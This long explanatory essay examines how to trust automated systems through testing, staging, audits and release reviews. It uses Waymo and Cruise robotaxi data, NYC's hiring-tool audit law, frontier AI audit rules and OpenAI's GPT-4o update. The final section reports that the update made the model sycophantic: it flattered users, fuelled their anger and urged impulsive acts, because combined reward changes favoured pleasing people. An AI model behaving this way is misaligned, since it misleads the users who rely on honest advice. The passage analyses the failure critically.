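California also requires a company to test with a safety driver, then without one, before it applies to run a commercial service. Ordinary cars need 50,000 miles of testing at each phase, and the company must also provide a safety case, according to *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The DMV can revoke a permit if it finds an "unreasonable risk", but Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door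 to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) points out that the rules don't define the phrase.

### Why test miles can't prove safety in advance

Suppose a car has fatal crashes at an average rate of *F* per mile. The chance that it drives *n* miles without one is (1 − *F*)^*n*, which is very close to e^(−*nF*). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *F*, a company needs so many clean miles that a car with rate *F* would have only a 5% chance of managing them:

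e^(−*nF*) = 0.05, so *n* = −ln(0.05) ÷ *F* ≈ 3 ÷ *F*

*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculates how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. At the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, they would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show this with 95% confidence. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance, and the company would replace the software many times before then.

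The required distance is probably longer. A single fatal crash raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, and the distance to 435 million miles. Even a car with one fifth the death rate of human drivers would have only a 55% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. If the car were 20% safer than human drivers, a company would need roughly 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of proving that it was safer at all.

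Less serious crashes are more common, so it takes fewer miles to measure them. The table applies the formula to the human crash rates that Waymo uses for the city streets it serves, and to Kalra and Paddock's national death rate.

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Clean miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |
| Crash in which an airbag opens | 1.61 | 1.9 million |
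| Crash with serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Death | 0.0109 | 275 million |

California's 50,000-mile requirement falls well short of all of these. An average human driver would have an 83% chance of covering that distance without an injury crash, and a driver twice as dangerous would have a 69% chance. The requirement may expose a very dangerous system, but a regulator has to rely on the safety case to find less obvious problems.

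Expanding in stages helps because each stage provides evidence for the next. After 14 million miles without a serious crash, a company can be fairly confident that its cars have serious crashes less often than human drivers do. If the cars then drive another 1.4 million miles under the same conditions, the company should expect at most 0.3 serious crashes, based on the highest crash rate that is plausible given that record. But this calculation doesn't apply if the next 1.4 million miles are on freeways and the first 14 million were not.

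Engineers can use simulation to test software on events that a fleet seldom encounters. If a specialist brakes to avoid a collision, they can simulate what the software would have done if she had not intervened. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are useful evidence about crashes that people have, but they provide little evidence about mistakes that only a machine would make.

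### What happened over 271 million miles

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, close to Kalra and Paddock's figure. The company compares its crashes with those it would expect from human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The totals in the last two rows below are calculated from its published rates and percentages.

| Crashes with an injury | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
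|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Involving a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| All injury crashes | about 1,023 | about 182 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | 3 | −95% |

The count includes crashes that other drivers caused. Rear-end collisions make up nearly half of Waymo's total and show the smallest improvement, possibly because many of them were other drivers hitting Waymo cars, though the table doesn't list those crashes separately.

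Waymo's crash figures come from reports required by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. The human figures come from police records for the same counties, exclude freeways, and are weighted towards the neighbourhoods where the taxis drive most. Police never hear about an estimated 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74%, instead of 82%.

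The reduction in injury crashes varies between cities mainly because human crash rates vary. Waymo's rate was 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human rates were 6.71 and 2.49. The reduction was therefore 90% in San Francisco but 65% in Los Angeles. Because the human rates affect the result so much, they are probably the first thing to examine when challenging Waymo's figures.

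Waymo's researchers wrote the main studies behind the comparison. The methods have passed peer review, and anyone can download the mileage and crash lists to repeat the calculation. Waymo also took part in a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, which used different evidence, insurance claims over 25 million miles, and found 92% fewer injury claims than among human drivers in general. The reduction was 90% when compared with recent car models, so newer safety equipment doesn't explain much of the gap.

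Quartz (2026), reporting an earlier edition of the figures, mentions analysts' objection that the taxis drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped. The results therefore don't show how the cars would do on an unfamiliar country road. The comparison is also less exact than Quartz suggests when it describes people driving identical routes at the same time. Waymo matches areas, not routes, and said in an earlier edition of its data page that it can't adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. The human group also includes drunk and distracted drivers. Doing better than that group means the taxis should reduce injuries overall, but no public data compare them with sober, professional taxi drivers, which is the comparison a passenger choosing between the two needs.

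*Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete. One gap is that crash counts omit harm that occurs without a collision. If a stalled taxi delays an ambulance and the patient dies, the death isn't counted. Waymo tracks stalled and obstructive cars as one of its 12 criteria, so it could publish those rates as well.

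Waymo's cars have still had strikingly few serious crashes. In Waymo's figures, human drivers have about one serious crash for every 18 injury crashes. At that ratio, Waymo's 182 injury crashes would have included about ten serious ones, but there were three. This is good news for Waymo, but it is also a reason not to use minor crashes to forecast major ones, because a machine's ratio can be higher or lower than people's.

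Rapid growth has not made the record worse so far. Between December 2025 and June 2026, total mileage rose by about 100 million miles. The published count of serious crashes stayed at three, while the number expected from human drivers rose from 38 to 58. A few recent crashes may be missing from the count because Waymo classifies serious crashes using police reports, which can arrive late. Waymo says it has not yet driven enough miles to draw a separate conclusion about deaths.

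### School buses

In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing, because children may be crossing the road. In September 2025 a bystander in Atlanta filmed a Waymo car driving around one, and NHTSA opened an investigation the next month. The school district in Austin, Texas, then said that Waymo cars had illegally passed its buses 19 times since the school year began in August. In December Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 vehicles, which meant updating it while the cars stayed in service.

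Waymo had installed that update by mid-November, but the district counted at least five illegal passes after the company said it had changed the software. Waymo declined the district's request to keep its cars off the road while children got on and off buses. In January 2026, after more violations, the National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents, opened its own inquiry.

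Staging can easily miss such a fault. Suppose a taxi meets a stopped school bus once every 20,000 miles and wrongly passes one in 50. It will do so once per million miles on average, so a 50,000-mile test has a 95% chance of missing the fault. A fleet that drives two million miles a week will wrongly pass about two buses a week. If engineers instead tested the car on 150 stopped buses on a closed track and it made no mistakes, they could be 95% confident that it wrongly passed fewer than one in 50. Miles are a poor unit for this risk, and Favarò and colleagues mention success rates per encounter as one way to test compliance with traffic rules.

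A company can also check a repair quickly when a fault is this frequent. Austin had roughly one violation a week, so about three weeks without one would have been good evidence of an improvement. Violations continued after the update, which was equally good evidence that the problem remained. Waymo's crash figures would not have included any of these violations unless a car had hit someone, so a company has a strong reason to listen to a school district as well as check its own dashboard.

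### Cruise: the crash and the concealment

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was Waymo's main rival in 2023. It had driverless cars in San Francisco, Phoenix and Austin and was preparing to enter several other cities. That August, a California regulator allowed both companies to charge for rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. A week later, after one of Cruise's cars collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet there.

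On 2 October a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car began pulling over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise's staff knew about the dragging by the next morning. They met regulators that day and tried to play them the full video, but connection problems interrupted it in several meetings, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. The company also left it out of the account it gave journalists. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, but no proof that employees had intended to deceive them.

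On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented their safety. Cruise stopped driverless service everywhere, and its chief executive resigned the following month. In 2024 Cruise paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports and admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business that December, citing the time and money needed to expand in a competitive market.

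The crash badly injured a woman and exposed a fault that could have hurt others, so a temporary suspension might have been justified even if Cruise had told regulators everything. But the fault could be repaired, and Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 to update their software. One serious crash also proved little about the cars' overall safety. Cruise had driven about five million driverless miles. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers would be expected to have one serious crash over that distance. Even with a perfect record, five million miles would have been too few to show that Cruise's cars were safer than human drivers.

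The concealment did wider damage because regulators relied on Cruise's own reports. If a company reports only a share *r* of its failures, it needs 3 ÷ (*rF*) miles without a reported failure, instead of 3 ÷ *F*, to provide the same evidence. At *r* = 0.5 that is twice as many miles, and if the company hides all its worst failures, no number of miles is enough. Concealing one crash therefore cast doubt on everything else Cruise had reported, and a software update couldn't remove that doubt.

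Honesty might not have saved Cruise. The company was losing a great deal of money, and General Motors might have given up anyway. Still, Waymo continued to expand after a recall for a fault that endangered children. The cases differ in other ways, including that no injuries were reported in Waymo's case in Austin, but Cruise would surely have had a better chance if it had described the dragging at the first meeting.

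### When the user decides how much freedom to give

AI companies often release new language models in stages too, but users of AI agents set some of the stages. Coding agents, for example, use a language model to write code and run it on the user's computer. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks for permission before each action by default, and users can turn on automatic approval.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.

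Anthropic thinks experienced users have switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but the figures could have other explanations. People who distrusted the agent may have given up long before their 750th session, which would raise the average among those who stayed. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. The Decoder plays down the rise in interruptions, writing that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

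Not every interruption is a sign of careful supervision, either. According to Anthropic, users supplied missing context or corrections in 32% of interruptions, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Nobody measured how many serious mistakes users missed.

A run of successes justifies some extra freedom. By the 3 ÷ *F* formula, a user with 50 clean sessions can be 95% confident that serious failures occur in fewer than 6% of sessions, and after 750 the limit is 0.4%. This holds only if she would have noticed a failure, the model has stayed the same, and her next tasks resemble the old ones. If she turns off approvals and also moves from small edits to a company's live database, she expands automation in both directions at once. Anthropic found a hint of this among business customers' agents, where people were involved in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks but only 67%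 on complex ones. Anthropic's own model classified the actions, and it tended to overestimate human involvement.

How much evidence she needs depends on how long a mistake would take to repair. Suppose approving each action takes her five minutes per session and would prevent every serious mistake. If a mistake takes 40 hours to repair, approving actions saves her time overall as long as mistakes would otherwise occur in more than one session in 480. She would need 1,440 sessions without a mistake to be confident that the rate is lower than that, nearly twice the 750 at which users in the study auto-approved over 40% of sessions. If she keeps a backup that she can restore in an hour, the threshold is one session in 12, and 36 sessions without a mistake are enough. She could therefore let the agent edit backed-up files without approval fairly soon, while still approving any action that deletes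 live data or sends a message to a customer.

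## New York City's hiring-tool law: audits by third parties

When regulators investigated Cruise's crash, they depended on what the company showed them. An audit can reduce that dependence because the auditor neither built the system nor runs it. Ng suggested using audits to check that an algorithm has little or no racial or gender bias. In July 2023, New York City became the first jurisdiction in the world to require such audits of commercial software. The requirement covers programs that help employers choose whom to hire or promote.

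### What the law requires

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers programs that use machine learning, statistics or similar methods to give candidates a score, label, ranking or recommendation, if the employer uses the result to "substantially assist or replace" its own judgement. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, defined that phrase narrowly. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached by other means.

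Suppose two employers buy the same résumé-scoring program. One gives the score 40% of the weight when choosing whom to interview and two other factors 30% each, so the law covers this use. The other gives the score 30% and a manager's opinion 70%, so the law doesn't require an audit.

An employer that uses a covered tool needs a bias audit from the past year. The auditor can't have helped to build, sell or use the tool, and can't work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. The city doesn't approve auditors or keep a list of them, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an FAQ from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection.

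The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website, including where the data came from and how many people of unknown sex or race the tool assessed. It must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool and what it assesses at least ten business days before using it. Candidates may ask for another selection process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one unless another law, such as disability law, requires it. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

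### Working out an impact ratio

The audit's main result is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the group with the highest rate.

| | Applied | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100 | 40 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Women | 80 | 24 | 0.30 | 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75 |

The auditor repeats this for each racial or ethnic group and for each combination of sex and race, because a tool can treat women and men alike overall and still disadvantage one group of women. In a sample audit in the city's rules, women's impact ratio is 0.98, but Native American women's is 0.79. The 0.79 is based on 17 applicants, seven of whom the tool selected. If the tool had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90.

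Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This prevents some meaningless figures, but it often leaves the smallest groups with no figure.

Under the four-fifths rule, set out in federal guidelines from 1978, enforcement agencies generally treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The women in the example fall below that threshold, though two more selections would have raised their ratio to 0.81. The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb, not the legal definition of discrimination, and it ignores the number of applicants. With only 180 applicants, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in six. But if a big company selected 4,000 of 10,000 men and 3,600 of 10,000 women, the ratio would be 0.90, well above the threshold, even though a gap that large would almost never arise by chance.

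New York City borrowed the ratio but not the threshold. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the figure on time, whatever it is, so an employer with a ratio of 0.3 can still comply. The law doesn't require any action after a bad result, although other laws still prohibit discrimination.

Many tools give candidates a score and leave the employer to decide how high a score is enough. The auditor of such a tool calculates the share of each group that scored above the median score of all applicants. This calculation can hide a disparity among the highest scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and the employer interviews the 20 with the highest scores.

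| | Men | Women | Women's rate ÷ men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored above the median | 50 | 50 | 1.00 |
| Scored in the top 20 | 15 | 5 | 0.33 |

The published ratio would be 1.00, although men were three times as likely as women to get an interview.

### Why a missing audit may not be a violation

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reported what applicants could find a few months after enforcement began. For the study, 155 trained students searched the websites and job advertisements of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each. They found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had published an audit.

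Wright and colleagues say these numbers can't prove that employers broke the law en masse, though they give that impression. An employer without a published audit might not use a hiring tool, might use one in a way the law doesn't cover, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might also have an audit but be hiding it, or have posted it somewhere the students didn't look. Some employers may have emailed notices to applicants, which the students would not have seen because they didn't apply for any jobs. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

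The researchers call this "null compliance". They can count employers that comply but not those that break the law, because each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered and doesn't have to tell anyone. A lawyer quoted by Law360 says this lets employers "unilaterally opt out".

The published results were nearly all good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below that level. Several of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

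Selective publication could easily explain the difference. Suppose 100 employers commission audits and half get a ratio below 0.8. If 20 employers with good results publish them and one with bad results does, the public sees 21 audits, 95% of them favourable. Wright and colleagues can't prove that this happened, but employers have an incentive to withhold bad results. A published ratio of 0.6 may help a rejected applicant sue, and the damages could far exceed the fine for not publishing, which is at most $547,500 for a year of daily violations.

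Some employers avoided the problem by no longer using the tools. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found employers doing so even without enforcement, and one company told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using them for jobs in New York. It's hard to say whether applicants benefited, because people will have made the decisions instead, and no law requires employers to audit human recruiters for bias and publish the results.

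### What the published audits measured

A larger collection of audits shows that even a published one may contain little information about the employer that posted it. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours finding 116 audits, published in 44 separate documents between July 2023 and November 2024. They found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies.

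In this collection, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. This figure and the nine in 386 measure different things. A full audit can contain 23 ratios (two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and 14 for their combinations), so even a small share of low ratios can leave many audits with at least one.

Missing data were a bigger problem. Many applicants don't state their sex or race, and the city forbids auditors to guess. In 83% of the audits, this information was missing for some applicants, and in several it was missing for more applicants than it was available for. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much difference the missing people could make. If *n* members of a group applied, *s* of them were selected, and *x* other applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate could be anywhere between

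*s* ÷ (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*n* + *x*)

The lower limit applies if all the unknown applicants belonged to the group and the tool rejected them, and the upper limit if it selected them all. Suppose a tool selected 40 of 100 men and 36 of 100 women, so the audit reports a ratio of 0.90. If another 50 applicants didn't state their sex, the women's rate could be as low as 36 ÷ 150, or 24%, and as high as 86 ÷ 150, or 57%. Dividing by the men's 40% gives a ratio between 0.60 and 1.43.

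By this method, 70% of the published ratios could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that this figure rests on an extreme assumption, since the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to a single group. When they made the more reasonable assumption that the unknown applicants had the same mix of sex and race as the others, the share fell to 28%, which still leaves a lot of uncertainty.

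The law allows audits to use "test data" instead of real applicants' data when an employer has had too few applicants, but it sets no standards for test data. In 16% of the documents, the auditors had used test data. In at least one case, they had generated the candidates' scores with a random number function, so the audit should find no bias whatever the tool does.

Employers that use the same tool may also pool their data. This gives the auditor more applicants, but the data in a bank's audit may then come mostly from people who applied to an airline. An employer using the tool for the first time can rely on an audit that includes no data from its own applicants. Readers of a pooled audit usually can't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted it.

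### Enforcement

The city relied on complaints to enforce the law, and it received few. Rejected applicants rarely know that software scored them, let alone whether the employer gave the score more weight than anything else.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes the findings, which cover July 2023 to June 2025. When the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the responsible agency. The agency had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies.

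The agency had some excuse. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the agency's head told a city council committee that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. But the agency could have asked the city's technology office for help with its reviews, and the Comptroller found that it had not.

The agency accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, written for a consulting firm that audits hiring tools. The agency promised to route complaints properly, track them, consult the technology office and monitor whether companies renew their audits each year. It said there was no evidence of widespread violations, and declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for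 finding violations without relying on complaints.

That refusal leaves the main weakness in place. Better handling of complaints won't help much if the people affected can't tell that they should complain. An agency that doesn't look for violations also can't treat a lack of evidence as a sign that there are few. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) ordered a study of how these tools affect employees.

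### What makes an audit worth trusting

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) made an early case for outside audits of AI developers. The researchers wanted developers to make verifiable claims, meaning statements specific enough to be tested against evidence and proved wrong. "Our hiring tool is fair" is too vague. A developer could instead claim, "Last year our tool selected women for nursing jobs at no less than 90% of the rate for men," though an outsider would need access to the data to test it. The paper proposed ten mechanisms, including third-party audits, rewards for people who find bias or safety problems, and a shared record of AI incidents. The researchers thought auditors could help verify developers' claims if the auditors had enough information about the system and strong professional reasons to be truthful.

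Local Law 144 bars auditors from owning a stake in the employer, but the employer or the vendor still hires them, so an auditor who wants the same work next year has a reason to please the client. Wright and colleagues cite research on air pollution that found false data from both third-party auditors and the companies they inspected. Suppose 80 of 100 tools are fair. A strict auditor passes all 80 and wrongly passes 4 of the 20 unfair ones, so 95% of the tools that pass are fair. A lenient auditor also passes all 80 but wrongly passes 18 of the unfair ones, so only 82% of the tools that pass are fair, barely more than the 80% a buyer could have assumed without an audit. Both auditors issue the same certificate, so a buyer can't use it to tell which kind of audit a tool passed. A city could reduce the problem by assigning auditors itself and paying them from a common fund. Clients then couldn't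 choose a lenient auditor, just as Goldman Sachs couldn't choose a different examiner when New York's financial regulator analysed its lending data.

Auditors also need enough access to test the claim they are auditing. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that Local Law 144 leaves auditors to work out how they get access to the algorithm, what evidence they collect and how they interpret it. The employer usually leases the software, so neither it nor its auditor can normally see the vendor's training data. An auditor can calculate an impact ratio from a list of past applicants and their results, but to find out why women get lower scores, she has to run the tool herself, perhaps by swapping the first name on a résumé and checking whether the score changes.

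If nobody sets the standard before an audit, employers and auditors can choose a favorable one afterwards, as researchers can in a trial. New York set the formula but left open which years and regions to include, and required only an explanation of the choice. An employer can therefore try several datasets and publish the best result without changing the tool.

Finally, someone has to act on a bad result. Under Local Law 144, an honest audit with a bad result mainly gives rejected applicants evidence for a lawsuit, so employers have a good reason not to publish it. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers send every audit to the enforcing agency, which would keep them all in a permanent public collection. This would make audits much harder to hide or replace. A legislature could also give employers a set period to fix a tool before the audit could be used against them in court, though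 that would weaken the claims of people the tool had already rejected.

An audit that fails these tests can do harm, because people may rely on it. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version apparently omitted the number of applicants in each group. Another document showed every result in green after a test without real applicants. Gerchick and colleagues also describe an auditor that declared tools to have "passed" when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published audit by that firm that reported a failure. A job seeker who reads such claims may be worse off than one who reads nothing, because she has less reason to ask questions.

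Without audits, people usually have to take the builder's word. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 813* (2026), describes a flight-booking system that American Airlines developed and extended to other airlines in the 1980s. An audit found that it listed American's flights first, even when they were longer or more expensive. The company's president didn't deny it and said the preference was the reason for building the system. Internal checks would not have corrected this, because the company was satisfied with how the system worked. Regulators later stepped in.

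Even New York's weak audits have been useful, since outsiders know about the random scores and missing data only because the law made employers publish something. The evidence so far favors improving audits over abandoning them, but it gives applicants little reason to trust a tool just because it has been audited.

### Audits for frontier AI developers

In 2026 lawmakers began to apply the idea of third-party audits to frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. These audits are harder than hiring audits, which use an agreed statistic. Nobody has an equally simple measure of whether a model might help someone make a biological weapon or break into computers without permission.

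Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) became law in July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the audit requirement applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. They must hire an auditor every year from January 2028.

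Illinois's frontier AI law improves on New York City's hiring-tool law. It bases the audit requirement on revenue, so a developer can't exempt itself by describing its product differently. It also sets detailed requirements for auditors' competence, conflict-of-interest screening and publication of reports, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). But the developer still chooses and hires the auditor. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For any company large enough to need an audit, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue, so the penalty alone is unlikely to change a major decision.

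The Illinois audit also concerns compliance, which isn't the same as safety. California, for example, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow their own safety frameworks. If a company promises to test for three dangers and does, an auditor can truthfully report that it kept its promise, even if a fourth danger is more serious. The report would still be useful, because outsiders otherwise can't tell whether a company follows its own rules, but it wouldn't show that the rules are good enough.

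California has started by setting standards for auditors. Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes SB 813, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, as a voluntary framework. The law creates "independent verification organizations", which must have suitable expertise, use credible methods and be independent of the companies they assess. A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. MLex (2026) calls the two laws a first step towards future audit requirements.

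This approach addresses a gap in New York's law, which lets anyone who meets the independence rule call herself an auditor. The version of SB 813 that the Assembly committee considered in July 2026 allowed auditors to be suspended for reasons such as conflicts of interest or serious misstatements in their reports. Under that version, a company also would not become liable merely for failing to meet a published standard. A voluntary system will mostly attract companies that expect to do well, much as New York's publication rule seems to have done.

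The federal government has relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives their reports. The committee is supposed to make sure the company fixes any problems.

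The fourth layer matters because it gives someone inside the company the job of acting on bad news. But the accord creates no legal duties, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method. The companies will meet to work out standards themselves, so they could influence the standard, pick the examiner and decide what to do about the result. They would risk only their reputations if they did any of this badly.

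The criticism has continued since. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), from late October, describes the accord as a light approach based on self-policing. It adds that a new federal task force, announced on 4 October, is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by early February 2027. In November, Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, wrote of a "giant loophole" in the accord and asked in a subheading who audits the AI auditors. The question is fair, though she runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter requirements.

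Anthropic and OpenAI also pledged in September 2026 to embed outside evaluators in their companies. This could solve much of the access problem, because an embedded evaluator can watch tests, talk to engineers and notice when a launch review leaves out an awkward result, instead of seeing only the documents prepared for a yearly visit. But she may come to like her colleagues and see problems their way, and the company can end a voluntary arrangement when it becomes inconvenient.

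In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a legal requirement for independent evaluation, which the California committee's analysis quotes at length. The evaluator would have no financial interest in the developer. She would see the company's unredacted risk report and its most capable models, and could expect reasonable answers to her questions. She would then publish a review saying whether she disagreed with the company's main conclusions and whether its redactions were appropriate. The company could protect confidential information but generally could not otherwise restrict what she published, including complaints about how it had treated her.

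Those terms would meet the test of access much better than Local Law 144 does, but they don't settle what happens if the evaluator thinks a model is too dangerous to release. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued the same month that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of models that fail high safety standards, as it can ground unsafe aircraft. Without such a power, the evaluator's main protection is her freedom to publish. If a company refuses to show her a test result, she can tell the public that it refused, which nobody could do for the regulators who met Cruise the morning after its crash.

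## OpenAI's release decisions: convincing the builder

Even under Anthropic's proposed terms, an outside evaluator would mostly review a judgement the developer had already made. Ng's advice, to convince oneself first, applies to that earlier judgement. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has published several accounts of changing its mind about a model. They show how a builder with plenty of evidence can still convince itself too easily.

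### Why builders fool themselves

A builder knows more about its system than anyone else, but it also chooses the tests. Engineers think of things that could go wrong, write tests for them, and fix the faults they find. By launch day the system does well on those tests partly because the team has spent months working on those same problems. Suppose a system has 20 serious faults. A team that thinks of 15 and fixes them all gets perfect test results, but so does a team that thinks of only eight and leaves 12 in the product.

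A sceptical builder can estimate what its tests have missed by asking two teams to look for faults independently. If one team finds *a* faults, the other finds *b*, and *c* faults appear on both lists, the total number is roughly

*a* × *b* ÷ *c*

If the teams find 12 and 10 faults, with six in common, the estimated total is 20. Together they have found 16, so about four remain. Ecologists use the same formula to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The estimate is probably too low for software, because two teams at the same company tend to overlook the same faults.

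Builders also want to ship, so after months of work on a system they may look for excuses for a bad result and accept a good one without question. Suppose a faulty system has a 20% chance of passing a test by luck. If the team accepts a pass but reruns a failed test up to twice, the system's chance of passing rises to 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. This can happen even if everyone is honest and has a plausible reason for each rerun.

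### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a language model used in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users instead of advising them honestly. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

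OpenAI updates such a model partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It also changed the model's memory of users and how fresh its information was. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

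In an invented example of how harmless changes can add up, the main reward signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.6 and 0.9. Which answer gets the higher total depends on how much weight the ratings get.

| Weight on users' ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| 35% | 0.73 | 0.705 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.75 |

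Suppose the weight starts at 20% and two teams each propose a change that adds 15 points. With either change alone, the honest answer still scores higher than the flattering one, but with both, training favours flattery.

Before launching the update, OpenAI ran offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. It then ran an A/B test, comparing a small number of users who got the new version with people who got the old one. The users with the new version seemed to like it. Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model, and some said its behaviour felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody identified the problem as sycophancy.

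Of Ng's six techniques, OpenAI was therefore using testing, gradual rollout and, after the launch, monitoring. It had also published its Model Spec, a description of how its models should behave, which partly serves as a statement of boundary conditions and explicitly discourages sycophancy. But none of its launch tests measured sycophancy, although its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI did not cite explanations or outside audits among its reasons for launching.

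The A/B test was a poor check for this fault because people often enjoy flattery. A larger test would only have measured that enjoyment more precisely. The test also relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback used to train the update. A good score therefore showed that the training had worked, but not that it had rewarded the right behavior. In O'Neill's terms, OpenAI was measuring whether users trusted the model more, when it needed to know whether the model was more trustworthy.

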